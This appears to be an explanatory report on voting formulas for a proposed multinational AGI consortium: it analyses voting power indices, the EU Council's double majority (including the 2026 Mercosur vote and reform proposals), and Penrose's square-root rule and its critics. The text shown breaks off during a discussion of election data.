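# Double-Majority and Square-Root Voting Formulas for a Multinational AGI Consortium

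## Votes, quotas and voting power

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people do. An AGI consortium, which so far exists only in proposals, would be an international organisation in which several states build such a system together. Members would contribute money, computer chips and researchers, and would accept that a common body, rather than each government alone, decides how the project trains, tests and uses the system. They must also decide how much each state's vote counts, and both of the obvious rules have opponents. If each state has one vote, a group of small members could outvote the state that supplies most of the chips, and that state may then prefer to build alone. Small members may never change a decision if votes are instead weighted by population, money or computing power.

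Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) is an informal and, by its own description, rough literature review, based partly on conversations with language models. It estimates that after the Second World War about 45% of intergovernmental organisations used majority voting, 35% unanimity and 20% weighted votes. Powerful states join weighted bodies more readily, but weaker members run a greater risk of exploitation in them. Forethought tentatively concludes that the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, refused weighted votes in 1994 and that the United States did not join as a result. Developing countries complain that weighted votes give them too little say in the World Bank. Small rich states seem to mind less, and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with about 1% of the votes.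 Forethought therefore thinks weighted votes are feasible among Western allies, though states may accept them only in lending institutions, or only where members contribute substantial funds. An AI project would probably meet the second condition.

A member's *weight* is the number of votes it casts, or its share of all votes. The *quota* is the share of votes, members or population that a decision needs to pass. A *winning coalition* is any set of members whose yes votes are together enough to pass a decision, whether or not they are allied. A *blocking minority* is a set of members that can stop a decision by jointly refusing it, and a member that can do this alone has a *veto*.

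Where only votes count, a group of members can block a decision if its combined weight exceeds the total minus the quota, because the remaining members cannot then reach the quota. With a quota of 65%, a single state has a veto if it holds more than 35% of the votes.

### Why weight is not power

A member's influence can differ from its voting weight. *Penrose voting system and optimal quota* (Słomczyński and Życzkowski, 2006) gives a simple example: a shareholder with 51% of a company's stock has 51% of the votes but, under simple majority, decides everything, so the holders of the other 49% have no influence on the outcome.

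A party can even lose power while gaining votes. In Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2004), *Voting in the European Union*, four parties hold 42, 24, 20 and 14 of the 100 seats in an imaginary parliament. The 24-seat party then breaks up, with half of its members joining the largest party and the rest splitting evenly between the other two. The party that had 20 seats now has 26 but no longer has any influence, because the largest party has 54 seats and therefore a majority on its own.

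The classic real example of a member with a vote but no voting power is Luxembourg between 1958 and 1972, in the European Economic Community, which later became the European Union. In the Community's Council of Ministers, France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg seemed overrepresented, with a quarter of West Germany's votes and a two-hundredth of its population. But its vote could change a result only if the members voting yes among the other five had exactly 11 votes between them, which was impossible because each of those five had an even number of votes.

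*Switching-Algebraic Calculation of Banzhaf Voting Indices* (2023) lists the smallest coalitions that could win: the three large states together, or any two of them with both Belgium and the Netherlands. Luxembourg appears in none of these. It could not help block a decision either, since a large state and Luxembourg together held 5 votes, leaving the others with exactly the 12 they needed. According to *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (Kovács, Petróczy and Pásztor, 2025), Steven Brams and Paul Affuso probably gave the first academic demonstration of this in 1976, after the rule had lapsed.

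The usual account omits part of the rule, however. Under the *Treaty establishing the European Economic Community*, 12 votes were enough where the treaty required a proposal from the Commission, the Community's executive. In all other cases, the 12 votes had to come from at least four members. Luxembourg could then decide the outcome when France, Germany and Italy were the only others in favour, because they had the 12 votes but needed a fourth member. This was the only one of the 32 possible splits among the other five members in which Luxembourg's vote mattered, so its influence was slight. That influence came entirely from counting members as well as votes, which the EU's present rule also does.

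### Counting the decisive votes

Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and mathematician, proposed a measure of voting power in 1946 while thinking about the new United Nations. The American lawyer John Banzhaf reached much the same idea in 1965 without knowing of Penrose's work. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure starts from all the ways the *other* members can divide into yes and no. A member's *voting power* is the share of those divisions in which its own vote decides the result. With n members there are 2^(n−1) such divisions, so a member that is decisive in s of them has a voting power of s / 2^(n−1).

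Three members are enough to do this by hand. Let A have 3 votes, B 2 and C 1, with a quota of 4. There are eight possible coalitions, including the empty one:

| Members voting yes | Votes | Result | Members without whom it would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | fails | – |
| A | 3 | fails | – |
| B | 2 | fails | – |
| C | 1 | fails | – |
| A, B | 5 | passes | A and B |
| A, C | 4 | passes | A and C |
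| B, C | 3 | fails | – |
| A, B, C | 6 | passes | A |

For each member, the other two can vote in four ways. A is decisive in three of them, so its voting power is 3/4. B and C are each decisive in one, so their voting power is 1/4 each. B has two votes to C's one but no more power, because either member's votes are enough to carry A over the quota, and neither can pass a proposal without A.

Penrose derived the measure from a member's chance of being on the winning side. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, explain that this chance is not enough by itself because it mixes influence with luck. If every member had voted by coin toss in 1958, Luxembourg would have been on the winning side half the time without affecting any outcome. Penrose therefore subtracted one half from the chance and doubled the result, which equals the share of cases in which the member's vote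 is decisive. For A the chance of success is 7/8, which gives 3/4 again. On the same measure, France, Germany and Italy each had 5/16 in 1958, Belgium and the Netherlands each had 3/16, and Luxembourg had 0.

Many authors divide each member's figure by the sum of all the figures, so that the shares add up to 100%, and call the result the Banzhaf index. For A, B and C it is 60%, 20% and 20%. The index is convenient for comparing members under one rule but misleading for comparing one rule with another. When Spain and Portugal joined the Community in 1986, all ten existing members lost voting power, yet Ireland's index rose because Ireland had lost less than most. The undivided figure is therefore needed to tell whether a state is better off under a different formula.

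Members' voting power is sometimes nearly proportional to their weight. Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American constitutional convention of 1787, feared that large states voting as blocs would have more power in the House of Representatives than their seats implied. Felsenthal and Machover (2004) calculate in *Voting Power Measurement* that the 13 states, voting as blocs, would have had power almost exactly proportional to their seats. Penrose had argued that the ratio of two members' powers approaches the ratio of their weights as the number of members grows, provided that the quota is half the total weight and no member is large. His proof was faulty, but the result holds in a wide range of cases. A consortium with few members, one of them very large, would not meet those conditions.

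### Stopping a decision and starting one

Voting power includes the ability to block a proposal that would otherwise pass and the ability to carry one that would otherwise fail. The American sociologist James Coleman separated the two in 1971. A member's *power to prevent* is the share of winning coalitions that would fail without it, and its *power to initiate* is the share of losing coalitions that would win if it joined. Both measures divide the number of times the member's vote is decisive, the first by the number of winning coalitions and the second by the number of losing ones.

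In the example, three coalitions win and five lose. A is decisive three times, so its power to prevent is 3/3 and its power to initiate is 3/5. B and C are each decisive once, so each has a power to prevent of 1/3 and a power to initiate of 1/5. A's power to prevent of 1 is a veto, because B and C together hold only 3 of the 6 votes, short of the quota of 4. A is not a dictator, because it still needs B or C to pass a proposal.

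Coleman also measured the whole body's *power to act*, the share of all coalitions that win, which is 3/8 here. In *The use of Coleman's power indices*, Leech (2002) gives voting power as twice the power to prevent times the power to act. For A, that is 2 × 1 × 3/8 = 3/4, the same value as before.

Whether the power to prevent and the power to initiate are worth separating is disputed. Życzkowski and Słomczyński regard them as sides of one coin, because under any given rule a member with more of one also has more of the other. That is true, but the distinction matters when choosing between rules. If A, B and C must decide everything unanimously, each has a voting power of 1/4, a power to prevent of 1 and a power to initiate of 1/7. If any one of them may act for all, as with a fire alarm (an example Leech takes from Coleman), each still has a voting power of 1/4, but the power to prevent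 is 1/7 and the power to initiate is 1. A state deciding whether to join would be unlikely to regard these rules as equivalent.

The Shapley-Shubik index, which Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, is the share of all possible orderings of the members in which a given member's votes first bring the running total up to the quota. It is 4/6 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. Felsenthal and Machover interpret it as a member's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide, which suits the spoils of office better than a decision that affects every member alike.

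### What a higher quota does

Raising the quota makes decisions rarer and blocking easier. The same three members show how, with the figures in the order A, B, C:

| Quota | Winning coalitions out of 8 | Voting power | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1, 1/3, 1/3 | 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/7, 1/7, 1/7 |

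At a quota of 4 a blocking minority needs 3 votes, at 5 it needs 2, and at 6 it needs only 1. When the quota rises, every set of members that could already block still can, and some new sets can too. A higher quota strengthens every blocker in that sense, but it does not raise every member's own voting power. At a quota of 5, C's power drops to zero, because A and B can each block alone and together need nobody else to pass a proposal. C is then in Luxembourg's position, and regains power only under unanimity. Treaty drafters have to check the actual weights, since a quota that looks protective may leave the smallest member with no power.

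A leading state would look at A's row of figures. A already has a veto at a quota of 4. Each further increase in the quota leaves its power to prevent unchanged and cuts its power to initiate, from 3/5 to 1/3 to 1/7. For any member with a veto, a higher quota can only reduce its influence.

Keynes made nearly this point in 1943, when the British and Americans were designing the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The United States, with 33% of the votes, wanted an 80% quota for major decisions, while Keynes preferred simple majorities. He objected that the American plan would reduce the United States' power to make changes as much as it would increase its power to stop them, and that gold-producing countries might use it to block a change in the dollar's gold value that Washington wanted. The United States could already block decisions at a quota just above 67%, so as long as its share held,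 raising the quota to 80% gave new blocking power only to other countries. The Americans still got their supermajorities, which Leech explains they wanted because they did not trust the new institutions. He finds that at the 85% quota for special decisions, the United States has total power to prevent action, but every other measure of power for the five largest members is close to zero.

The jumps in the table are so abrupt because there are only three members. For an EU Council of 27, Leech found that the power to prevent rises with the quota but not dramatically, even for the larger states. Decisions become much harder to pass as the quota approaches unanimity, under which only one of the 512 possible coalitions of nine members wins. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes, whose work Forethought summarises, describe a trade-off in which raising the quota protects states from decisions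 against their interests but makes decisions harder to reach.

### A rule is not a forecast

All these measures are *a priori*. They treat every division of the members as equally likely, as if each government tossed a coin, so they describe the voting rule but not the members' views. Kovács and colleagues, who use the indices themselves, note that they leave out political ties between states. Życzkowski and Słomczyński likewise accept that some coalitions are more likely than others in practice.

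Leech defends the coin-toss assumption as a reflection of governments' rights, since each member may vote either way, rather than a theory of how they behave. Penrose thought it less unrealistic than it sounds, because a representative's future decisions are hard to predict. These arguments are reasonable when drafting a treaty that will outlast the governments that sign it. They are weak for predicting next month's vote, and they fail where two members have committed to voting together.

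Such a pact changes the calculation, so the partners' combined power is not the sum of their separate figures. In Felsenthal and Machover's calculation for 1958, the voting powers of France, Germany and Belgium add up to 0.8125, but the three would have had 0.75 as a single bloc with 10 votes. The coin-toss figures are therefore somewhat suspect for a consortium of close allies. Whether a state has a veto depends only on its weight and the quota, not on what the other members think or how often they agree.

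## The double majority in the EU Council

The Council of the European Union adopts about 80% of EU legislation by a double majority of states and population, which EU law calls a qualified majority. One minister from each of the 27 member governments votes. No member can block a decision alone under this rule, because that would take more than 35% of the EU's population, and Germany, the largest member, has 18.5%.

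According to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, a proposal passes if at least 55% of the members (15 of 27) vote in favour and those members represent at least 65% of the EU population. A blocking minority must contain at least four members, so a proposal that only three members oppose passes even if the other 24 represent less than 65% of the population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Where the treaties require unanimity, however, an abstention does not prevent adoption, under Article 238 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in the consolidated text of the European Union (2016).

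The 55% threshold applies to proposals from the Commission or from the High Representative, who runs the EU's foreign policy. For any other proposal, the threshold rises to 72% of members, or 20 of 27, while the population threshold stays at 65%. Eight members can then block a proposal by number alone, compared with 13 for a Commission proposal. The eight smallest members together have only 3.2% of the population. A Commission text is therefore much easier to pass than a rival one. Article 238 also does not mention the four-member minimum for a blocking minority for these other proposals, so as worded it would let three large states block one.

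### Who can block today

The Council updates its population figures every January. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) puts the total for 2026 at 452.2 million, so a group that wants to block by population needs more than 158.3 million people. Germany has 18.5% of the total, France 15.2%, Italy 13.2%, Spain 10.9% and Poland 8.3%. Romania and the Netherlands have about 4% each, and every other member has less than 3%. Those figures give the following results for a Commission proposal:

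| Members voting no | Share of population | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France | 33.6% | No |
| Germany, France, Italy | 46.8% | No, only three members |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 47.0% | Yes |
| Italy, Spain, Poland, Belgium | 34.97% | No |
| Italy, Spain, Poland, Netherlands | 36.4% | Yes |
| The 13 smallest members | 9.6% | Yes, by number |

France and Germany together fall about 6.1 million people short of 35% of the EU's population. Adding any state at least as populous as Bulgaria would take them past 35%, but a blocking minority needs at least four members. In all, 20 groups of three states hold more than 35% of the population, 18 of them including Germany, and none can block a decision alone.

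The four-member minimum for a blocking minority barely weakens the three largest states in practice. Germany, France and Italy need only one more member to block a proposal, and any of the other 24 will do, including Malta, with 0.13% of the population. The 27 members can form about 134 million possible coalitions, and the minimum changes the result for only 20 of them. In those cases, three large states oppose all the other members, which is when the smaller members would most want protection.

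### When only some members take part

Some EU measures bind only part of the membership. In January 2026, for example, the member states' ambassadors agreed in principle to use enhanced cooperation, in which a group of states goes ahead without the rest, for a loan instrument to Ukraine, according to the Council of the European Union's *Summary Record Permanent Representatives Committee* (2026). A fixed floor of four would make little sense in a group of varying size, so Article 238(3) replaces it with a formula. The 55% and 65% now refer to the participating states and their population. A blocking minority must include the smallest number of members that can together hold more than 35% of the participants' population, plus one. (The Council's web page bases this 35% on the EU population, but the treaty text refers to the participating states.)

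For all 27 members, the formula would give the usual four, because it takes three states to exceed 35% of the population and the formula adds one. In a small group where one member alone exceeds 35%, it gives two. Germany, for example, would have 55% of the population in a group with Austria, Ireland, the Benelux countries, Denmark, Sweden and Finland.

Four imaginary states illustrate the floor's effect in this case. A has 50% of the participants' population, B 30%, C 15% and D 5%. Since 55% of four members is 2.2, a decision needs votes from at least three of them.

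| Rule | Winning coalitions out of 16 | Voting power of A, B, C, D |
|---|---|---|
| 65% of population only | 6 | 3/4, 1/4, 1/4, 0 |
| 65% of population and 55% of members | 4 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 |
| The same, with the floor of two | 5 | 3/8, 3/8, 3/8, 3/8 |

If only population counts, D has a vote but no power, like Luxembourg under the 12-vote rule of 1958. Counting members as well gives D as much power as B, which has six times D's population. A still has a veto, because B, C and D together have only 50% of the population. The floor removes that veto because A now needs a partner to block, so B, C and D can pass a decision against it. Any three members can now pass a decision, and population no longer affects the result.

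The treaty's 72% rule for proposals from other sources also applies in these smaller groups, and in this example it still means three members out of four. But the clause contains no floor, so as worded it would restore A's veto over every proposal that did not come from the Commission or the High Representative. A treaty that copied the EU's percentages without the floor would give a dominant member a veto, regardless of any protections for small members.

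### A close vote: Mercosur, January 2026

In January 2026 the Council approved the signing of a trade agreement with Mercosur, the South American bloc of Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and Uruguay, after 25 years of negotiation. The Council's summary record for 9 January confirms that the ambassadors agreed on the texts and chose a written procedure, but it does not list each country's position, which the press reported. Il Sole 24 Ore counted 21 members in favour, five against (France, Poland, Hungary, Austria and Ireland) and Belgium abstaining. Country Guide's *EU states back record South America trade deal after 25 years* reports the same split, citing an EU diplomat and Poland's agriculture minister.

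| Not in favour | Share of population |
|---|---|
| France | 15.2% |
| Poland | 8.3% |
| Belgium (abstained) | 2.6% |
| Hungary | 2.1% |
| Austria | 2.0% |
| Ireland | 1.2% |
| Total | 31.4% |

The opponents had enough members to form a blocking minority, but they were 3.6 percentage points short on population. The 21 supporters represented 68.6% of the population, about 16.1 million people more than they needed. Germany, Italy, Spain, Romania and the Netherlands each had more people than that, so any one of them could have reversed the result by changing sides. None of the other 16 could have done so, because their populations were smaller and the agreement had six more members behind it than the rule required.

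Il Sole 24 Ore nevertheless wrote that the majority was achieved "thanks to Italy's yes". According to The Brussels Times' *EU governments approve controversial Mersocur trade deal after 25 years of talks*, the text had failed to reach a qualified majority in mid-December, and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen then offered budgetary and regulatory changes on agriculture to win over Italy. If Italy had voted against the deal, the opposing countries would have represented 44.6% of the EU's population.

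Under the rule, Italy was no more decisive that day than Romania, which has a third of its population. Italy could bargain because it was undecided and large enough to change the result, but a count of coalitions only accounts for whether a country is large enough.

### The case for two tests, and the objection

A double majority combines the idea that states are equal, as members of a union they joined by treaty, with the idea that citizens are equal whichever state they live in. Applying either principle alone can produce results that are unfair under the other. If the Council counted only states, the 15 smallest could pass a law while representing 13.7% of the EU's population. If it counted only population, the five largest states, which have 66% of it, could outvote the other 22. Under the present rule, the five largest need at least ten other states to pass a law, and the 15 smallest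 need several large states.

The price is that more proposals fail. The 14 largest members have 90.4% of the population and still cannot pass anything without a fifteenth.

A further, practical argument for the double majority is that population shares change with the yearly statistics, so the Council does not have to renegotiate them. CVCE's *Evolution of qualified majority voting in the Council* shows that the older system needed new tables of votes or new quotas at each enlargement from 1973 to 2007.

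The main objection is that two tests make it hard to see who holds power. Luxembourg is one of 27 members (3.7%) and has 0.15% of the population, but its influence depends on how often each test decides a vote, which neither figure shows. In the example of four imaginary states, B, C and D have equal power, which would be hard to guess from their population shares of 30%, 15% and 5%. Supporters of square-root weights argue that a single weight and a calculated quota would make power visible in the treaty itself.

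This objection has some force, but a single list of weights can mislead just as badly, as Luxembourg's one vote in 1958 did. The double majority also makes it easy to tell whether a state has a veto, since one only has to compare its population share with 35% and check the floor, without calculating an index. Finding finer differences in influence, such as those between Spain and Poland, takes a computer.

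### From the Nice weights to the Lisbon rule

Before the double majority, governments bargained over how many votes each member had in the Council. Under the Treaty of Nice, Germany, France, Italy and the United Kingdom had 29 votes each, Spain and Poland 27 each, and the smaller members between 3 and 14. From 2007 a decision needed 255 of the 345 votes, or 73.9%. It also needed the support of a majority of the members if the Commission had proposed it, and two-thirds otherwise. Any member could also demand a check that the supporters represented at least 62% of the EU's population.

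Votes under the Nice rules were far from proportional to population. Poland had 93% of Germany's votes, but on the 2026 figures it has 45% of Germany's population. The Treaty of Lisbon replaced these votes with the double majority, which the Robert Schuman Foundation traces to the earlier draft European constitution. Poland campaigned in 2007 for square-root weights instead, and helped delay the new rule. It took effect on 1 November 2014, but until 31 March 2017 any member could still ask for a vote under the Nice rules.

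The six members that withheld support for the Mercosur agreement in 2026 lost under the double majority, but they would have blocked it under the 2007 Nice weights. They would have had 97 votes (29 for France, 27 for Poland, 12 each for Belgium and Hungary, 10 for Austria and 7 for Ireland), and a blocking minority needed 91. They would also have blocked it after Brexit if the Council had removed the British votes and kept the quota at the same percentage.

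Lisbon also revived the *Ioannina compromise*, a device to slow down narrow majorities, named after the Greek city where ministers first agreed on it in 1994. A group of members that comes close to a blocking minority can ask the Council to delay the vote and keep looking for a solution for a "reasonable time", after which the majority can still vote. From 2014 the group needed three-quarters of either the population or the number of members required for a blocking minority. Since April 2017 it has needed 55% of either, which is 19.25% of the EU's population (just above Germany's share) or eight members.

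The United Kingdom's departure in 2020 changed the arithmetic again, although the rule stayed the same. An earlier copy of the Council's calculator, industriAll Europe's *Voting calculator*, gives the UK 12.79% of the population of 28 members. Removing the UK raised every remaining member's share by about 15%. France and Germany together now have 33.6% of the population, compared with about 29% if the UK still had its old share.

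Groups that had relied on the UK lost far more than they gained from this increase. Before Brexit, the UK, Spain, Poland, Romania and the Netherlands together had 36.6% of the EU's population, enough to block a decision. Without the UK, the other four have 27.4%. The members' test became slightly easier to pass, since a decision had needed 16 of 28 states (57.1%) and now needs 15 of 27 (55.6%). Blocking by number still takes 13 states. A consortium that defines its thresholds as percentages would face the same kind of shift whenever a large member left, and the two biggest remaining members would gain most in absolute terms.

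### The proposal for 60% and 60%

Costa, Schwarzer and colleagues made the most prominent suggestion for changing the percentages in September 2023. The French and German governments had asked these twelve experts how to prepare the EU for up to ten new members. They mainly wanted to replace unanimity with qualified majorities in all remaining policy areas, except for treaty changes and the admission of members. They expected resistance because small and medium-sized states "fear domination by the larger ones", which can much more easily organise a blocking minority. To make majority voting more acceptable, they suggested requiring, for example, 60% of members representing 60% of the population.

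| | 55% and 65% | 60% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Members needed to pass | 15 | 17 |
| Members that can block by number | 13 | 11 |
| Population share of that many smallest members | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Population needed to block | more than 35% | more than 40% |
| Groups of three above that share | 20 | 4 |

Small states would gain in two ways. Eleven of them could block a proposal by number, down from 13 now, and large states would need a larger share of the EU's population to block one. For example, France and Germany could no longer block a proposal with only Austria and Hungary, since the four have 37.8% of the population. *Franco-German Group of Experts Deliver Report on EU Reforms* (2023), from the Polish Institute of International Affairs, interprets the change as a gesture to small and medium countries because it would make blocking by population harder. It adds that the expert group's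 report is not the official position of either government.

The benefit to medium-sized states is less certain. In the Mercosur vote, either Romania or the Netherlands could have blocked the agreement under the present rule by joining the opposition. With a 40% threshold, neither could have, but Germany, Italy or Spain still could. With the votes actually cast, the agreement would have passed under either threshold. The new percentages would also not obviously make decisions easier to reach, since they lower one requirement and raise the other.

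Besides the percentages, Costa and colleagues proposed that a state could declare a vital national interest and ask for the matter to go to the heads of government, who would look for a consensus. The Council would decide by qualified majority whether to send it there, so the state would not have a veto. States could opt out of whole policy areas that moved to majority voting. For the most sensitive decisions that now need unanimity, the experts suggested "unanimity minus one", under which at least two states would be needed to block a decision.

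### Where reform stands in late 2026

The 60/60 idea has not advanced. It would require a treaty change, which every member must approve, and governments have since concentrated on which policy areas the Council decides by majority instead of on the percentages. LB.ua's *11 країн ЄС пропонують скасувати право вето у зовнішній політиці* (2026) reported on 1 September that eleven members had signed a letter calling for less use of the veto in foreign policy and a gradual move to qualified majorities. They included Germany, France and Spain but also Luxembourg, Denmark and Finland. None of the Baltic states signed. Small states see the veto as a last resort against the influence of larger members, as Mediafax's *Adio, Veto! România și alte 10 state vor o revoluție* explains. The eleven signatories, with 62.5% of the EU's population, would fail both tests of the double majority.

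The Commission took a similar position on 6 October. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *European Commission proposes majority voting in EU on sanctions* (2026), the Commission wants to use *passerelle clauses* for sanctions, tax fraud and fiscal measures in energy policy. These clauses allow governments to move a policy area from unanimity to majority voting without amending the treaties. The Commission also proposes qualified majorities for the intermediate steps of accession talks. The reported proposals would not change the 55% and 65% thresholds. According to e15's *Už žádný další Orbán. Brusel chce kvůli potížistům osekat právo veta*, the Commission hopes to avoid treaty change because attempting it would probably cause the reforms to fail, but governments have never used a passerelle clause, and activating one also requires unanimity.

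The Commission proposes restricting the veto for states that join later. Mondaq's *European Commission Proposes Internal Reforms For EU Enlargement* (2026) describes accession treaties under which new members could not veto some decisions on countries still waiting to join. Montenegro, for example, could not hold up Albania's accession to extract concessions. In their first 15 years, new members could also lose their voting rights for serious democratic backsliding without the unanimous decision now required. Imposing such terms on a state that wants to join is easier than taking a veto from a current member.

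Enlargement will change how the double majority works even if nobody amends the rule. If Montenegro, Albania, Moldova and Ukraine joined, the Council would have 31 members, and 18 of them would have to vote in favour. Costa and colleagues expect Ukraine to be the fifth-largest member and the other candidates to be among the smallest.

Critics doubt that the Commission's approach will be enough. Before the Commission published it, the former MEP Andrew Duff predicted in *If Enlargement Fails, So Will the Union* (2026) that more abstention and more cooperation among smaller groups would not keep the institutions from seizing up as the EU grows. Internationale Politik Quarterly's *The Art of the Package Deal* (2026) objects that the Commission lists familiar options without a way to overcome opposition, especially from smaller states. The 60/60 proposal was meant to overcome this opposition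 by offering small states more weight in majority votes in return for their vetoes, whereas under the October package they would give up their vetoes without gaining any weight.

The heads of government have committed to little so far. Diario Las Américas' *La Unión Europea afina reformas internas, se prepara para su ampliación* reports that they "took note" of the package at their October meeting, and Deschide.md's *Consiliul European cere reforme pentru extinderea UE și pregătirea instituțiilor europene* reports that they also asked the Council to examine it.

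## The square-root rule and the premises of Penrose's argument

Under the square-root rule, a state's voting power in an international body should be proportional to the square root of its population. Penrose proposed the rule in 1946 for the United Nations General Assembly. According to Machover's *Penrose’s Square-Root Rule and the EU Council of Ministers* (2007), Penrose, like many people at the time, hoped the UN would grow into a kind of federal world government. Penrose's example, which Gelman, Katz and Bafumi quote in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (2004), was that a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million.

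The Cold War soon ended those hopes, and scholars forgot the rule. Banzhaf reinvented it in 1966 for American county government, and in the late 1990s academics began to recommend it for the EU Council. Słomczyński and Życzkowski list several international associations that have used it, including the International Mycological Association and the World Federalist Movement. Governments have been less keen. Sweden proposed something similar for the Council in 2000, but only as a convenient way to give larger states more votes in total and fewer per head. The proposal won little support.

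### From coin tosses to a square root

Penrose's argument concerns two-tier voting, in which citizens choose governments and the governments' delegates then vote in a common body. A citizen's vote changes the common decision only if it decides the national result and the national result decides the common one. If these two events are independent, their probabilities multiply:

citizen's influence = chance of deciding the national vote × voting power of the delegate

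Suppose a state has an odd number of voters, N, and each decides how to vote by tossing a fair coin. Any given voter decides the result when the other N − 1 split evenly. With five voters, the other four can vote in 16 ways, 6 of which are two against two, so the chance is 6/16, or 37.5%. In general, this chance is the number of ways to choose half of the other N − 1 voters, divided by 2^(N−1). For large N it is very close to √(2/(πN)), and even for five voters the approximation gives 35.7%.

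The square root appears because chance deviations partly cancel out. In N tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads typically falls within about ½√N of N/2. The range of likely results therefore widens in proportion to √N, and an exact tie is a single result within that range.

A voter in a state of 4 million then has a 1 in 2,507 chance of deciding the national vote, counting every inhabitant as a voter. In a state of 100 million the chance is 1 in 12,533. The larger state has 25 times as many voters, but each is still a fifth as likely to be decisive, so its delegate needs five times the voting power to give citizens of both states equal influence. If the small state's delegate has a voting power of 2% and the large state's has 10%, a citizen of either state has an influence of about 1 in 125,000 on the common decision. If the delegates' power were proportional to population instead, citizens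 of the large state would have five times as much influence as citizens of the small one. If both delegates had the same power, citizens of the large state would have a fifth as much influence.

Penrose also derived the square root from the net number of people a delegate speaks for. If a country of 100 voters divides 51 to 49, the delegate's vote pleases 51 people and displeases 49, a net of two. If each of N voters decides by coin toss, the average margin is about √(2N/π). That is 1,596 votes in the state of 4 million and 7,979 in the state of 100 million, again a ratio of one to five.

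The two results are closely connected. An average margin of 1,596 votes out of 4 million is 1 vote in 2,507, and the chance that one voter decides the result is also 1 in 2,507. Grimmett (2018), in *On Influence and Compromise in Two-Tier Voting Systems*, points out that Penrose stated one of these laws and proved the other without noting how they were related. Grimmett relates them by distinguishing two kinds of influence. *Absolute influence* is the chance that changing one person's vote would change the result, which is the Penrose-Banzhaf measure. *Conditional influence* is the chance that a proposal passes when that person votes yes, minus the chance that it passes when the person votes no, so it also reflects any correlation between that person's vote and the others.

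Grimmett proves that if a state's voters are all alike and yes and no are equally likely, the average margin is always N times the conditional influence. The margin is the number of voters on the winning side minus the number on the losing side, so its average is the sum, over all voters, of each one's chance of winning minus their chance of losing. For each voter, this difference equals the conditional influence.

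An example with three voters shows how the two kinds of influence can differ. If all three toss coins, each is decisive half the time. The margin is three votes in a quarter of cases and one vote in the rest, so it averages 1.5, which is three times each voter's chance of being decisive. If the three always agree, the margin is always three and each has a conditional influence of 1, but each has an absolute influence of 0 because none of them can change the result alone.

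Penrose's argument needs four premises:

- Citizens of all states should have equal influence.
- Citizens vote independently and are as likely to vote yes as no.
- Each delegate votes as the national majority wishes.
- A treaty can make each state's voting power proportional to its weight.

Critics have mostly attacked the independence premise.

### When a nation's opinion moves together

Grimmett replaces the fair coin with a coin whose bias everyone in a state shares. Each proposal has a randomly drawn probability of a yes vote, which is the same for every citizen, and the citizens then vote independently with that probability. The mathematician Werner Kirsch calls this the *collective bias* model. It favours neither side in advance, because a 70% probability of voting yes is as likely to be drawn as a 70% probability of voting no.

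Grimmett works out two cases besides independent voting. With *uniform bias*, every mood from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With *polarised bias*, the mood is always either one third or two thirds in favour. For the same two states, his formulas give the following:

| How citizens vote | Chance that one voter decides (4 million; 100 million) | Average margin in votes (4 million; 100 million) | Ratio of margins |
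|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 1 in 2,507; 1 in 12,533 | 1,596; 7,979 | 1 to 5 |
| Uniform bias | 1 in 4 million; 1 in 100 million | 2 million; 50 million | 1 to 25 |
| Polarised bias | practically zero in both | 1.3 million; 33.3 million | 1 to 25 |

With uniform bias, both of Penrose's routes lead to weights proportional to population. With polarised bias, the route through absolute influence gives no usable weights. The chance of a tie is less than 10^−100,000 in the smaller state and vastly smaller in the larger one, so no practicable set of weights could make citizens' influence equal. The route through the average margin still works, and it again gives weights proportional to population.

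Shared opinion has this effect because it does not cancel out. When citizens decide separately, yes and no votes offset each other, and the margin tends to be a smaller percentage of the vote in a larger population. A recession or a scandal pushes the whole electorate the same way and moves the same percentage of voters in a large state as in a small one, so the resulting margin grows in proportion to the number of voters.

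A small shared shift in opinion is enough to make a state's average voting margin nearly proportional to its population rather than its square root. If everyone voted by independent coin toss, the national vote share would typically vary by about 0.025 percentage points in a state of 4 million and 0.005 points in a state of 100 million. Suppose that national mood also shifts everyone's probability of voting yes, typically by one percentage point. The average margin is then about 64,000 votes in the small state and 1.6 million in the large one, a ratio of almost exactly 1 to 25. Individual chance would still matter more than the shared shift only in communities of fewer than about 2,500 voters.

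In *Invariably suboptimal*, Kirsch and Langner (2010) defend the square-root rule by saying that it holds as long as the correlation between voters is not too strong. But even a very weak correlation violates this condition. With a typical shift of one point, two citizens picked at random would agree 50.02% of the time instead of 50%, and that is enough to replace the square root with near-proportionality in any real country.

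The rule can still hold under a different kind of dependence, in which people influence only those near them. Grimmett borrows a model from the physics of magnets, in which voters sit on a grid and tend to copy their neighbours. If this tendency is weak, a larger state contains more neighbourhoods that vary independently, so the average margin still grows with the square root of population. Above a critical strength, agreement spreads across the whole grid and the margin grows in proportion to population. Election data are needed to tell which case real electorates resemble.

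### What election results show

Gelman and his co-authors tested the prediction that large electorates have much closer results. If voters tossed coins, the percentage margin would shrink in proportion to n^(−0.5), where n is the number of voters. If size made no difference, the exponent would be 0. The best-fitting exponent for state results in American presidential elections from 1960 to 2000 was −0.16.

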